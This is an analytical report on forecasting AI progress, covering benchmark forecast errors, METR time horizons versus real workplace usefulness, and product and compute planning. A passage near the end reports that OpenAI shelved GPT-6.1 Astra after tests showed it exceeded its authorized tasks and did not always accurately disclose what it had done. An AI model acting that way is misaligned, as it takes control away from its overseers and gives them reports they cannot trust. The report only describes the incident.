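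### Whether forecasters usually underestimate

The 2022 tournament gives the best support for the belief that forecasters underestimate AI progress. Its organisers fixed the questions years in advance, and AI did better than expected on all four of the AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights. For example, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Across the four results, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate progress in every technology. However, these forecasts looked about three years ahead, rather than months.

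Over shorter periods the pattern is weaker. In the 2025 survey, two medians were too low, one was too high and two were nearly exact. One of the nearly exact medians, 40% for FrontierMath, was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median around 30% below the eventual score, and those made afterwards had a median around 10% above it. The published median combines both groups, whose errors offset each other.

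Forecast errors look more one-sided than they are because few people write a post to report that their forecast was roughly right. Most of the cases that circulate are surprises, and in 2026 most surprises have been that AI did better than forecast. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote about a surprise in the other direction. The choice of questions also affects the record. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that she chose her milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them disproportionately easy for AI systems.

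The rows in the two tables are also not fully independent. Three are forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified that were too high for much the same reason. Cybench appears twice. The horizon forecasts for 2026 depend mainly on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two models from one developer. Counting each benchmark once, and METR's two horizons as one, leaves seven separate measures. Results were clearly above the forecasts on perhaps four of them.

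Some of those four benchmarks, or the sources of their scores, changed after people had made their forecasts. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI later corrected OSWorld's year-end result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the survey's error. FrontierMath's content stayed the same, but its scores came from different organizations. The 24% after o3 was OpenAI's own figure, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. Using only Epoch AI's results, progress over the year was 22 points rather than 17.

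A general belief in fast progress did not make people much better or worse at forecasting either. Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Several of the people behind *AI 2027* ranked near the top, with Jonas Vollmer 10th of 413, even though AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did worst on questions where they had expected too much. For 2026, forecasters can correct a more specific bias, which is relying on the long-run trend after the pace has picked up. The experts' forecast for the 80% horizon and Cotra's starting point both did this.

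### What error to expect six months ahead

Too few of the forecasts looked six months ahead to give a reliable figure for that period. Most of the settled forecasts looked about a year ahead. Some test periods in Pimpale and colleagues' backtests were as short as two months, and the panel's LiveCodeBench forecast failed within weeks. Greenblatt's implied forecast for February 2026 is the only one that covers almost exactly six months, and the final measurement was so uncertain that the forecast may not have been wrong.

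Benchmark scores forecast a year ahead have a rough typical error of 12 points. That was the approximate root-mean-square error, the measure used in the backtests, on the survey's four percentage benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues' two high-elicitation forecasts, made eleven months ahead, had the same typical error, compared with 9.5 points in their backtest of the same method. The error at six months would be about 6 points if errors grow in proportion to time, or about 9 if they grow with its square root. Both estimates assume a benchmark with room to rise and a forecast that is either a median of many forecasts or a fitted trend. One person's guess would probably be less accurate.

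Time horizons don't support even that much. For a forecast six months ahead, a planner could reasonably allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction. That covers Greenblatt's error after the adjustment for new tasks, but not before it. This margin is a judgement, and the published interval for Opus 4.6 alone is wider.

Checking whether 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time, to within 10 percentage points, would take about 60 independent results, but the tables above contain only seven measures. Monthly panels could supply enough results in a few years if each question specified in advance the benchmark version, the elicitation method and the rule for handling cheating.

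## From a forecast score to ability that can be used

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score exactly and still mislead someone who plans around it. The November edition of *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks from its own staff that would take a person two to four hours. Five months earlier, METR had estimated that Mythos Preview could complete benchmark tasks that take a person about three hours 80% of the time. Both figures can be right, because work inside a company differs from benchmark tasks in ways that a score doesn't capture.

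### Tasks that a program can score

METR listed five differences between its original tasks and real ones. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes them as part of a broader attack on the benchmark. The tasks are scored automatically, and none involves working with or competing against other agents. Few require using a limited resource sparingly, few punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

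METR scored its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors, and no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result, because those tasks are closest to what software engineers do. The result is good evidence that messy work was harder for the models of early 2025, the best of which had a 50% horizon of about an hour. But messy tasks may also be longer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from messiness.

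Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. A forecast based on checkable tasks therefore extrapolates from the skills that developers find easiest to train.

Kinniment and colleagues added judgement tasks in November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

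Models are improving at this work too. METR rated models' evaluation designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably clear that bar without being good enough for METR to use. Forecasters can extrapolate very little from two ratings a year apart, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

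### Success half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to the alarm that followed METR's result for Mythos Preview. He objected that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. He added that METR's graph covers only software work and that very few exponential trends continue indefinitely.

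The reliability objection is the strongest of the three for a planner. If Mythos Preview's success rate falls with task length as Opus 4.5's did, its horizon shrinks from about three hours at 80% reliability to 13 minutes at 95%. The 13-minute figure is rough because a fitted curve is a poor guide to occasional failures on easy tasks. Even so, a user who needs 95% reliability can't plan around the headline number.

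ShellBench, a test of everyday work with emails, calendars and receipts, measured consistency by running each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, yet it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. About 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, a failure that a company would have missed if it counted only correct results.

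How reliable a model needs to be depends on how much harm a failure does. An agent that works half the time may be useful to a researcher who can see at once that an experiment has crashed, but probably not to a business that sends its answers straight to customers.

Marcus's warning that exponential trends eventually slow is surely right over a long enough period. It is harder to use in a six-month forecast because it doesn't include a date, and the forecast depends on whether growth slows within those six months.

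### Missing context and other people

Lee points out that real workplace tasks often connect to other tasks and involve other people. The goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was good. Benchmarks usually remove these complications because a task needs clear instructions and a settled answer before anyone can score it.

OpenAI tried to test more realistic work with GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations in which experts compare a model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. The share of comparisons won by OpenAI's models rose from about 10% to about 35% in a year. But Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models did best when the prompt contained all the necessary context. They seemed weaker in occupations where people build connections over time or have to work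 out what a client really wants.

How long a person takes on a task also depends on how well they know its context. For its original task suite, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people who knew the field but had no background in the particular task. An engineer who has worked on a codebase for years can be far quicker. If that engineer needs six minutes for a task that takes a capable newcomer an hour, a model that completes it saves the company six minutes of the engineer's time, although METR's scale counts it as a one-hour task.

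Agents can also do more than their scores suggest when the instructions are complete. They have written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months and were well beyond the agents' measured horizons. A company whose work comes with precise specifications and good tests may therefore need to discount a forecast score less than one whose staff spend most of their time working out what the problem is.

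### Training aimed at the test

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl warn in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real applications. The most obvious case is a model that has already seen the answers. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 task families from the largest part of METR's original suite and found that eleven had public solutions and the tasks in another ten were public.

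Leaked answers don't appear to explain much of the trend, because most models' horizons barely changed when METR left out the public tasks. Training on similar problems is harder to detect. A developer that trains its model on thousands of automatically scored practice tasks will raise the model's results on METR's private tasks as well as the public ones, so leaving out the public tasks won't reveal the effect. The improvement is real, but it may not extend to tasks that look different.

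### The cost of checking

Someone also has to find out whether the agent succeeded. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected human time is

c + (1 − p)T

and the agent saves time only when c is less than pT. At OpenAI's success rate of 46%, a three-hour task is worth delegating if checking takes less than about 83 minutes. Many checks are quicker than that, which helps explain why people use agents that fail more often than not. The calculation assumes that the checker finds every mistake. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which appears complete can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct.

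METR's developer trials measured the combined effect of these drawbacks. In the first trial, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks in their own projects, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The tools of early 2025 slowed the developers by 19%, even though models of that period could already complete some benchmark tasks that take people an hour. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also cites this slowdown.

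METR's later work with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up. METR considered the new estimate unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks that they might have had to do unaided. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial would tend to understate the benefit. The original 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it remains a useful example of how much benchmark success and time saved can differ.

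In July 2026 METR tried another approach, which expresses the costs of human labour, computing power and running the model in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person produce the same improvement. The model is cheaper for budgets below that point, and the person is cheaper above it. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed.

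METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR checked the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 carefully and found they were only random noise. The human figure is very uncertain. The models also started from a version that volunteers had already optimised heavily, so the results are weak evidence about easier research.

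### What agents complete inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's autumn 2026 data come from ordinary work rather than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same title as the November one, explains that an AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

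The November update reports estimated success without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single horizon for "research" would have misled a manager in charge of any one of these.

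Even so, OpenAI's staff value the agents highly. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices. A survey asked researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. A separate question asked the same about headcount, and the median answer was 40%. The survey had 101 respondents, according to a Russian technology news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Stated preferences are weak evidence of productivity, but they suggest that an agent can be very useful well before it is reliable.

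In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that benchmark trends badly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimated that agents inside OpenAI complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time, after raising the figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google, which had published a similar chart for a single period, was about nine minutes. He then converted capability index scores into METR-style horizons, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. The resulting horizons were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

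### Whether Naam compares like with like

Naam's ratios imply index-based horizons of 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. METR had not measured an 80% horizon as long as either on its original suite, where Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours. Using 3.1 hours instead of 8.8 would reduce the OpenAI ratio from 33 to about 12. A ratio of 12 is too low, because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, but the drop shows how much the ratio depends on extending the five-point rule beyond METR's results.

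The human times also differ. METR's are for people new to the task, while OpenAI's estimates are for work its own researchers would otherwise do. Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster than METR's engineers. If the full tenfold difference applied, the remaining gaps would be 3.3 and 4.1. It may not apply in full, because an AI classifier's estimate of how long a task takes may not reflect an insider's speed.

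METR also gives every model the same tasks, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They may avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the success rate, or hand over their most tedious debugging, which could lower it.

Naam's comparison therefore doesn't establish that models are 33 times worse at real tasks than at equivalent benchmark tasks. Many planners don't need to know how those compare, though. If a company wants to know how much of its employees' time a model will replace, it should keep the part of the discount that reflects their knowledge of the context. Naam is right that nobody should treat a horizon derived from an index as a number of hours saved at work.

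### A constant gap and a widening one

Even a very large gap need not spoil a forecast of growth. If usable ability is always a fixed fraction 1/k of the benchmark horizon, and both double every d months, then

delay = d × log₂(k)

With a four-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap delays usable ability by about 20 months. The 3.3-fold gap that remains after the full allowance for context delays it by about seven. Witkin's criticisms of METR's tasks mostly concern this fixed fraction. He argues, for instance, that METR timed too few people, mostly from its staff's network, and distorted the times by paying them by the hour. But he also notes that models had improved at a similar rate at 50% and 80% success.

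A widening gap is much more damaging. The table starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI and assumes that the benchmark horizon doubles every four months. In one case the horizon at work also doubles every four months, and in the other it doubles every eight. All horizons are at 80% success.

| Months from now | Benchmark horizon | Horizon at work, constant gap | Horizon at work, widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
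| 0 | 8.8 hours | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 70 hours | 2.1 hours | 45 minutes |
| 24 | 563 hours | 17 hours | 2.1 hours |

Agents would complete an eight-hour day's work at 80% success after about 20 months with a constant gap, but after 39 months with the widening gap. A planner who measured today's gap accurately but assumed it would stay constant would therefore expect this ability more than a year and a half too early.

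Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, it would be a more serious problem for forecasters than the factor of 33.

The answer from OpenAI's published percentages is less clear. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates, the 50% horizon is about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a pace at which it would take about a year and a half to double. If we instead assume that the curve has the same slope in both months, both horizons double in about three and a half months. Four percentages are too few to determine which description is right, and the 80%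 horizons are far shorter than the two-hour tasks that supplied the data.

The 80% horizon might also lag because some requests omit a crucial fact, which can make an agent fail whether the job takes ten minutes or ten hours. If one request in ten were impossible for such reasons, no improvement in the model could raise the success rate above 90%, and the 80% horizon would be unusually short. Naam tried to correct for this. The size of his correction matters much more at 80% than at 50%, because an 80% success rate leaves much less room for other failures.

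OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. The success rates understate the agents' progress if researchers began to delegate harder work of the same estimated length, and overstate it if researchers learned which jobs suit an agent. A company that wants to measure its own gap can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed sample of past tasks, with their original files and instructions, and rerunning it on each new model. The sample has to stay out of training data, and someone has to judge results that a program can't score. Two or three rounds would give an early indication of whether usable ability is keeping up with the benchmark trend.

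## Planning products for models that do not exist yet

A company that has measured how well current models do its own work still has to decide when to start building for better ones. Building takes months, so a product designed for today's model may be out of date at launch, but designing for a much better model risks launching a product that doesn't work.

Suppose a new feature has to complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time. The best model's 80% horizon is now 30 minutes, and the feature takes five months to build. The wait for a good enough model is

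months until ready = d × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

where d is the doubling time. Here the horizon has to double once, so the wait is d.

| Doubling time | Model ready | Feature ready if work starts now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Month 3.6 | Month 5 | Feature is 1.4 months late |
| 7 months | Month 7 | Month 5 | Feature is 2 months early |

A planner can use the same formula to sort features. In five months the 80% horizon would reach 49 minutes at the slow doubling time and 79 minutes at the fast one. Work can start now on features that need a horizon of up to 49 minutes, because the model should be ready by launch in both cases. Features that need more than 79 minutes can wait. The one-hour feature falls between the two, so the decision depends on whether starting too early or too late would be worse.

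The smooth trend line also doesn't show the gaps between model releases. If a new model comes out every three months, a company will wait an average of a month and a half after the line reaches the level it needs.

### What each error costs

A late feature loses sales, and perhaps customers who sign up with a rival. A feature built too early ties up a team with nothing to sell, and some of the code may need rewriting by the time the model is ready. Suppose each month late costs $150,000 and each month early costs $100,000.

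| Decision | Cost at the fast doubling time | Cost at the slow doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | $210,000 | $200,000 |
| Start in two months | $510,000 | $0 |

Starting now has the lower expected cost if the fast case is more than 40% likely. The general rule comes from considering a short delay to the start. If the model won't be ready when the feature is finished, the delay saves the cost of being early, E. If the model will be ready, the delay adds the cost of being late, L. With P as the probability that the model is ready by the time the feature is finished, waiting stops being worthwhile when

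P = E / (E + L)

With the costs above, the threshold is 100/250, or 40%. If being late costs three times as much as being early, the company should start once P reaches 25% and accept that it will usually finish too soon. If being early costs three times as much as being late, it should wait until P reaches 75%.

Being slightly early may matter less than the horizon suggests. On METR's type of curve, with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes already completes 73% of one-hour tasks. After five months it would complete 78% at the slow doubling time and 82% at the fast one. In the slow case, the company that finished two months early would miss its 80% target by only 2 percentage points. That shortfall matters if a contract guarantees 80%, but hardly at all if users check every result.

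### What reliability and price to promise

The same flat curve means that high reliability takes a long time to reach. The table shows how long it takes to reach different success rates on one-hour tasks, assuming the same starting point and slope.

| Success rate promised | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 3 | 11 months | 21 months |
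| 95% | 4.7 | 17 months | 33 months |

These estimated waits are rough, particularly at 95%, where the curve is least trustworthy. Even so, a company that expects a model to reach 80% reliability by launch shouldn't promise 95% a few months later. It can offer shorter tasks at higher reliability, or have a person check the results.

Setting a price also requires a forecast when running costs are falling. Meta's personal agent, Muse, is expensive to run, and the company wants to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Suppose a similar service costs $10 per user per month today. If costs fell tenfold over the year at a steady percentage rate, they would average about $3.90, and a fixed price of $4 would cover them. If costs fell only threefold, they would average about $6.10, and at that price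 the company would lose roughly $2 per user per month. Meta's figure is a target, and the company also plans to bring in revenue early. According to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would start making money from Muse sooner than it normally does with new products.

### Which workarounds to leave out

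When a model does a task poorly, engineers can add detailed instructions, split the task into smaller steps or write software that corrects common mistakes. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, considers most of this work temporary. In Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, a transcript of a February 2026 interview, he estimates it improves performance by perhaps 10 to 20%, and that the gain disappears with the next model. He says none of Claude Code's software from six months earlier was still in use.

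Whether a workaround is worth building depends on how long it will be needed. In the worked example, a workaround that raised success on one-hour tasks from 73% to 80% would give the same gain as one doubling. If it took a month to build, the company would benefit for 2.6 months at the fast doubling time and six months at the slow one. A quick fix could be worth building in either case, but a workaround that took four months to build would be obsolete before it was finished if progress was fast.

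Cherny's 10 to 20% is too low for some work. Better scaffolding improved the performance of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by much more, and a company that left out improvements that large would have a much worse product until the next model arrived.

Old workarounds can also do harm. According to notes by the programmer Simon Willison, the standing instructions for the model in Claude Code recently shrank by 80%. Lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' results worse, so a team needs to test its product with each old workaround removed, as well as with each new one added.

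Some software around a model remains useful no matter how capable the model becomes. When Anthropic adapted Claude Code for people who don't program, it ran the agent's code in a virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the user's computer, and added protection against deleting files. A more capable agent still needs limits on what it may access or change, and a company can build those limits without forecasting what future models will be able to do.

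### How the timing of Claude Code worked out

Cherny advises founders to build for the model of six months from now. His own product took longer than that to reach the point of writing all his code. He began work on it in September 2024 and Anthropic released it in February 2025, when it wrote about 10% of his code by one of his accounts and 20% by another. In Versolexis' *Head of Claude Code*, a transcript of a second interview, he puts the share at about 30% in May and 100% in November, 14 months after he started.

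Claude Code was therefore early, and Cherny says it was not a hit at first. Being early had little downside, though, because he worked alone for the first couple of months and colleagues soon found smaller jobs that the models of the time could do, such as running routine commands and writing tests. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Claude Code is built* reports that usage grew more than tenfold in the three months after its general release in May 2025, and that annualised revenue passed $500 million.

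In May 2025 Cherny also predicted that by the end of the year programmers might not need an IDE, the program they normally edit code in. He says he extended the growing share of code that Claude wrote, but his recollections of that share in his own work make the result less obvious. If it grew from 10% in February to 30% in May, it would reach 100% around the end of August at the same growth rate. If it started from 20%, the date moves to February 2026. He may have had better data for the whole company, but an uncertain starting figure can move a launch date by half a year.

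He was wrong about the interface. He expected Claude Code's original text-only terminal to last about three months, but it was still there a year later. He couldn't have predicted this from a trend in coding ability, because it depended on how programmers liked to work.

This account comes from someone promoting a successful product. Cherny mentions that most of his earlier prototypes at Anthropic never shipped. People who built for a future model that disappointed them have less reason to give interviews, so Claude Code shows that the approach can work but not how often it does.

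### Advice from companies that sell models

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave similar advice in *Which Companies and Verticals Will Be Steamrolled by OpenAI*, a podcast interview from April 2024. He said start-ups could either assume that models would stay about as good as they were and build around their weaknesses, or assume that models would keep improving quickly. The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup* reports that he thought 95% of start-ups should choose the second strategy, but that many had chosen the first.

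Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, called the company's approach "model maximalism". According to Lenny's Newsletter, this means a team should build for abilities that are just emerging instead of adding extensive support around current ones. Lenny Distilled quotes him advising founders whose product barely works to keep going because the models would be great in another couple of months.

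Two months is too short on the average trend, because at a four-month doubling time the success rate in the worked example would rise only from 73% to 76%. A particular skill can improve much faster when a developer trains for it, and Weil could see which skills OpenAI was training. Founders who follow his advice without that knowledge need enough money to wait much longer.

Altman and Weil also had a commercial interest in what they recommended. A start-up that designs its product around better models will have to buy them, and the seller loses little if those models arrive six months late. Anthropic had the same interest in its *Q&A* with Ramp, a financial company and customer that refuses to build for the model that exists today. The advice is still sound in one respect, because a product that only corrects a model's weakness will lose its value when the weakness disappears. The founder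 of an AI start-up, replying to Altman in Fortune (2024), said the company was using the technology to solve real problems for its users, which is a better basis for a business than a gap in the current model.

### Private tests for each new model

A public trend can suggest when to look for an ability, but a company needs its own test to find out whether a model has it. *Kevin Weil*, a profile that summarises his interviews, reports his view that a model's reliability on the specific job determines the whole design of a product, and that 60%, 95% and 99.5% reliability call for different designs. At 60%, a product might offer several drafts for a person to choose from, while at 99.5% it might act first and report afterwards.

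The team should set the pass mark and the highest acceptable cost per task before the new model comes out. Otherwise it is easy to justify a launch after seeing a good result. The test also has to be large enough to compare models. With 50 independent tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points either way, so the team could not reliably distinguish it from the previous model's 73%. Telling the two scores apart would take about 250 tasks for each model, or fewer if both attempt the same ones. A small private test is still enough to detect that an idea has gone from hopeless to promising, which is often all a team needs to know at first.

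Failed ideas should stay in the test set. Cherny recalls spending time on a memory leak with the usual debugging tools while a newer colleague asked Claude Code, which found the fault first. He says he keeps having to relearn what the models can do because his understanding of them is about six months out of date. Routinely testing failed ideas on each release would correct that without anyone having to remember to retry them.

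The formula gives a first date for revisiting an idea. If the current horizon is 30 minutes at 80% success, an idea that needs four-hour tasks at the same success rate is three doublings away, or 11 to 21 months. The starting horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the idea might be ready one doubling sooner. In the meantime, the team can run an inexpensive automated test on every new model and save its own time for the ideas that start to pass.

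### When agents improve more slowly than planned

Zuckerberg reorganised Meta around AI agents. On 2 July 2026 he told employees that the agents had not progressed as quickly as he expected, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected*. Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations* reports that he also admitted the restructuring had gone less smoothly than planned and said benefits might appear in three to six months.

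Meta had considered going much further. Globes' *מטא מכה את התחזיות* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a plan for agents to take over much of the staff's work, with scenarios for cutting some teams by up to 60%. Meta backed away from the plan because investors had doubts, employees resisted and the technology was limited.

It isn't clear what forecast Zuckerberg had relied on, so his statement can't be scored like the forecasts of benchmark results. But in the first half of 2026, METR's results for new models were exceeding many forecasts, while Zuckerberg was disappointed in agents even though Meta had strong reasons to want useful ones. The difference between a benchmark score and usable ability could explain this, but so could weaknesses in Meta's own models or in how it introduced them.

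Acting too early was also much more harmful than it would be for a single feature, where the product team can work on something else for two months. A company can't easily rebuild a department after cutting more than half of it. By the rule above, a change this hard to reverse should wait until the ability has almost certainly arrived, and preferably until the company has tested it on the department's work.

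Meta had more success with Muse in the autumn. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October, and about a quarter of users were active each day. But Muse is a consumer product that people use mostly for shopping, so its popularity is weak evidence of whether agents could replace the work of Meta's staff.

### When the model exists but the release does not

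A product plan can also fail when the capability forecast was right. OpenAI had intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). OpenAI shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model went beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

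Capability evaluations could not have predicted this, because the problem was how the model tended to behave. Capability and behaviour may be connected, however. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and ensuring it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Agents also need persistence to finish long jobs, so if that trade-off continues, the models that most extend the time horizon may be the most likely to come out late.

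The delay in this case was fairly short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A company that had planned for an October release therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, assuming the new version could do what the company needed.

Planners can add an allowance for release delays to the date they expect a model to be ready. In the worked example, a delay of up to 1.4 months wouldn't postpone the launch at the fast doubling time, because the feature would still be unfinished. At the slow doubling time, a two-month delay would increase the wait for the model from two months to four.

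The allowance probably needs to grow. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's new safety cases, which require stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, will slow its releases. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some of their companies' unreleased models might never reach the public. Neither company has announced such a decision. If one did, its internal models could keep to the trend while the models customers can buy fell further behind.

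### What a developer and its customers can each plan

A developer can plan its products and its models together. Anthropic had long intended to teach its models to code first, then use tools, then operate computers, and Cherny describes Claude Code as part of that sequence. In Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, he says the model and the product are now the same thing for Anthropic. When a product team finds a weakness, it can ask the researchers to train the next model to fix it, and can try that model before any customer does.

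A company that buys access to models can't do any of this. It has to combine a public trend with its own tests, and it learns the release date when everyone else does, unless the developer has given it early access. The developer may also launch a competing product.

The main advantage of a company that builds on other developers' models is that it can change suppliers. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a company with a good private test could try the newest Claude or Gemini model on the same tasks within days, while OpenAI's own product teams had to wait. Switching works best if the product doesn't rely on behavior specific to one model. It offers less protection against industry-wide delays, and Anthropic told Axios that it too had postponed a stage of training to strengthen security.

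Customers may also know more than developers about the work. A hospital or an accounting firm knows which mistakes are dangerous and how long its specialists take, and can judge better than a developer whether an 80% success rate is useful. In the months before a better model arrives, it can collect test cases, connect its records and agree on who will check the results. These preparations are useful with any supplier's model, so they lose little value if the forecast is wrong.

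## Computing power, investors and rivals

A developer that runs short of computing power may wait more than a year for new capacity, while a customer can switch to another model within days. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Capability forecasts are much less reliable that far ahead. Over 18 months, a time horizon grows sixfold if it doubles every seven months and 23-fold if it doubles every four.

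Even with a correct capability forecast, a developer deciding how many chips to order has to predict how many customers will want the new ability, how much they will use it and how much computing power each task will take. Demand seems harder to predict than scores, as it was for respondents to the 2025 survey, who badly underestimated AI developers' revenue.

### Planning for tenfold growth

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company was short of computing power. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annualised rate in the first quarter. In CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, a transcript from the same event, tenfold growth is the top of a range that starts near zero.

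An annualised rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted all year. Demand growing 80-fold a year triples in a quarter, while demand growing tenfold a year multiplies by 1.8. By the end of that quarter, revenue and usage were about 1.7 times the most the plan allowed for. They would have reached eight times that level only if the pace had lasted a full year, but growth soon slowed.

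| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Annualised growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About threefold (implied) | 80 times (Amodei's figure) |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36 times |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6 times |

The revenue figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later.

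Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. A plan for tenfold growth would have fallen short by less than a fifth. Much of Anthropic's error was in the timing, because a large part of the year's growth came in a burst. Revenue understates demand, though, since Anthropic could not serve everyone who wanted to buy. Anthropic might have seen from the trend in evaluation results that coding agents were becoming useful for longer jobs, but not that customers would triple their use in a single quarter.

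### The cost of ordering too little

Anthropic rationed its computing power. In April, Tech Brew (2026) reported that stricter usage limits and frequent outages were pushing some business customers to competitors. The problem persisted into November, when a survey by the analyst firm Futurum, cited by Patience, found that limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits came from the plan a company had chosen, so the survey doesn't measure the shortage alone.

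The company also rented capacity at short notice. Fortune (2026) reports that the shortage pushed it into a partnership with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops competing models. *Anthropic, Amended*, an analysis by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), puts the SpaceX agreements at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

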